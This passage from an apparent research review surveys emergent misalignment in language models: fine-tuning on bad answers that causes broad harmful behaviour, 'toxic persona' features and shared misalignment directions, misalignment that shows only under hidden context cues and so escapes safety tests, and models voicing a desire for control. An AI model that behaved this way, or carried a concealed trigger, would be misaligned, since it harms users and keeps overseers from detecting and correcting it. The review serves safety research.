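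Other kinds of training can have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and every dataset produced broad misalignment. So did reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. However, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible, and stopping training earlier often prevented the misalignment.

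Misalignment also spreads more easily between topics than between tasks. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers in each of the 12 combinations and tested it on all of them. A model trained to tutor badly on one topic usually tutored badly on the others too, but was less likely to write harmful critiques. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, since a request for a summary leaves less room for a harmful answer than a request for advice.

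### Persona features

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause of the misalignment inside GPT-4o. They ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning on bad answers, then tested the top 1,000 by adding each one to the original model's activations. The feature with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

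Their explanation is that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. When the model is fine-tuned on bad answers about cars, strengthening a malicious character lowers the loss by making those answers more likely. The same character also gives bad answers on other subjects. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and linked them to stories about villains and domination in web text.

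Nadaf summarizes a separate 2025 study led by Soligo, which found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets developed similar directions for misalignment. The cosine similarity between the directions exceeded 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one direction cut a model's misalignment rate from 17% to 0.25%, and removing the same direction from two models trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

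Some of the components are also shared. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each pushed the model towards its misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies, whereas two random lists of five would share even one head only about 7% of the time. The researchers then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output.

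| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads restored | With random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The rates come from only nine test questions. The copies also started from the same model, so training was more likely to change the same heads in each.

Nadaf tested whether the shared structure exists before any harmful training. He ran the unmodified model on the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. The directions computed from these differences overlapped across medicine, finance, sports and code about 650 times as much as random directions. Adding them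 to the unmodified model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%.

However, the model trained without these directions also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data. Removing them may therefore have stopped the model from portraying any bad character, not just from carrying one over to other tasks. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead deleted a small set of weights before fine-tuning. Their models still learned the narrow bad behaviour but showed less misalignment elsewhere. Deleting weights identified using one topic usually also reduced the misalignment caused by training on another.

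### Why a general disposition can be easier to learn

Training on bad medical advice is compatible with at least two rules: "give bad advice" and "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else". *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared general and narrow solutions of this kind and found the general one much easier to reach, judging by measures of efficiency and stability.

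The persona account would explain this, because if a malicious character already exists in the model, the general rule only requires strengthening it, while the narrow rule also requires confining it to medicine. This explanation resembles the compression argument for learned search, since the narrow rule includes an exception and so takes longer to describe. The reinforcement learning result of Wang and colleagues also supports it, because rewards produced broad misalignment even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example.

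Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrow solution by varying the learning rate schedule while training a Qwen model on risky financial advice. No run fitted the training data at least as well as another run while behaving clearly better on other questions. They tested only one model and one dataset, and did not change the data to discourage the general solution.

### Misalignment tied to a context

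Training favours a narrower rule when the data also includes good behaviour in other contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest normal. In another experiment, they mixed 20% insecure code with 80% helpful conversation. Both models seemed well behaved until a question resembled the harmful part of the training data.

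| Harmful training data | Test | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fish recipes | Bored on a road trip | 0% |
| Fish recipes | Bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |
| Insecure code | Ordinary questions | Below 0.4% |
| Insecure code | The same questions, with answers formatted as a Python string | 22.3% |

Later training on good behaviour can hide the problem in the same way. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour on their tests by training on a few hundred harmless examples. But Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code, and then on 10,000 helpful examples, could still give misaligned answers to prompts with code-related cues.

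These results show that the misaligned disposition varies with context but is broader than a habit of writing insecure code. When the cue is present, the model misbehaves in ways that never appeared in the training data. A disposition can therefore affect many topics while depending on a narrow trigger, and a developer who does not know the trigger may see no sign of the disposition in safety tests.

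*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studied models trained with prompts that made a bad behaviour seem acceptable, a technique meant to stop the behaviour from spreading. The behaviour returned more strongly for prompts whose activations were closer to those in the training context.

### One disposition or several

The evidence for a single direction of misalignment comes largely from datasets in the same format, in which a user asks for advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of datasets. In an Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. Format accounted for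 some of the difference. In a Qwen model, the direction from medical advice had a similarity of only 0.46 with the direction from the same advice rewritten as code.

Li and colleagues also found that misalignment was strongest on questions whose activations in the original model were close to those of the training data. The correlation between distance and misalignment averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only prompted to act evil showed no such trend, so the researchers reject the idea that fine-tuning simply switches the model to an evil persona. Their results are compatible with a weaker version of this idea, in which fine-tuning strengthens a persona more in some contexts than in others.

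Misaligned models also differ in how they misbehave. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour across eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. The evidence best fits several broad dispositions, each shared across many topics, rather than one for everything or one for each topic.

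### Incoherent failures

If one objective governed a model's behaviour, we might expect its failures to be consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times and splitting their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average result, and variance measures how much the results differ between attempts. Incoherence is variance divided by total error, which is bias² plus variance. Suppose a model's code passes a test on 20% of attempts, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0. The average is 0.2, which is 0.8 below a perfect score, so bias² is 0.64. The variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, the total error is 0.8, and incoherence is 0.2. A model that always fails has an incoherence of 0, while one that passes on 90% of attempts has an incoherence of 0.9. High incoherence therefore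 means that the model doesn't repeat the same mistake every time, and a model that performs very well can still have it.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Failures became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although about as accurate, so the difficulty of the questions does not fully explain the pattern. Larger Qwen models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones.

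Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail unpredictably, as in an industrial accident, than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. But incoherence is weak evidence against a shared objective, as one of their own experiments shows. They trained transformers to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Every model had the same single objective by design, yet as the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so the remaining error became more incoherent. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models learned the objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. A language model could likewise have a stable aim and pursue it erratically.

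Training had also rewarded a known right answer on most of the tasks, so there was little reason for a wrong goal to appear. The researchers expect bias to dominate in more capable models if training rewards the wrong thing.

### From a shared disposition to an objective

A persona feature changes how a model answers, but it does not compare options. To show that a disposition had become an objective, researchers would have to find that the model chose different means in different tasks to reach the same end. The studies of emergent misalignment mostly scored single answers, which cannot show this. Other evidence suggests that models' priorities are not very stable. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that models have structured priorities when values conflict, but these priorities depend on how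 researchers elicit them.

Even so, a developer cannot assume that separate skills come with separate goals. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained models to answer like an evil, flattering or dishonest character in one domain, such as health. The traits carried over to careers and car maintenance, although the evil trait carried over less strongly. Training on the evil character barely changed scores on a broad test of knowledge, so a disposition can change across domains while skills stay largely the same.

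Narrow training can alter a disposition that the general model uses in many domains. This weakens the proposal to prevent learned optimizers by keeping each system's tasks narrow, at least when every specialist starts from the same general model. Merging the specialists could spread the change further. Askin and colleagues found that a student model inherited its teacher's misalignment through on-policy distillation, the method DeepSeek used to combine its specialists. This happened even though the prompts were harmless and the student trained only on text it had written itself.
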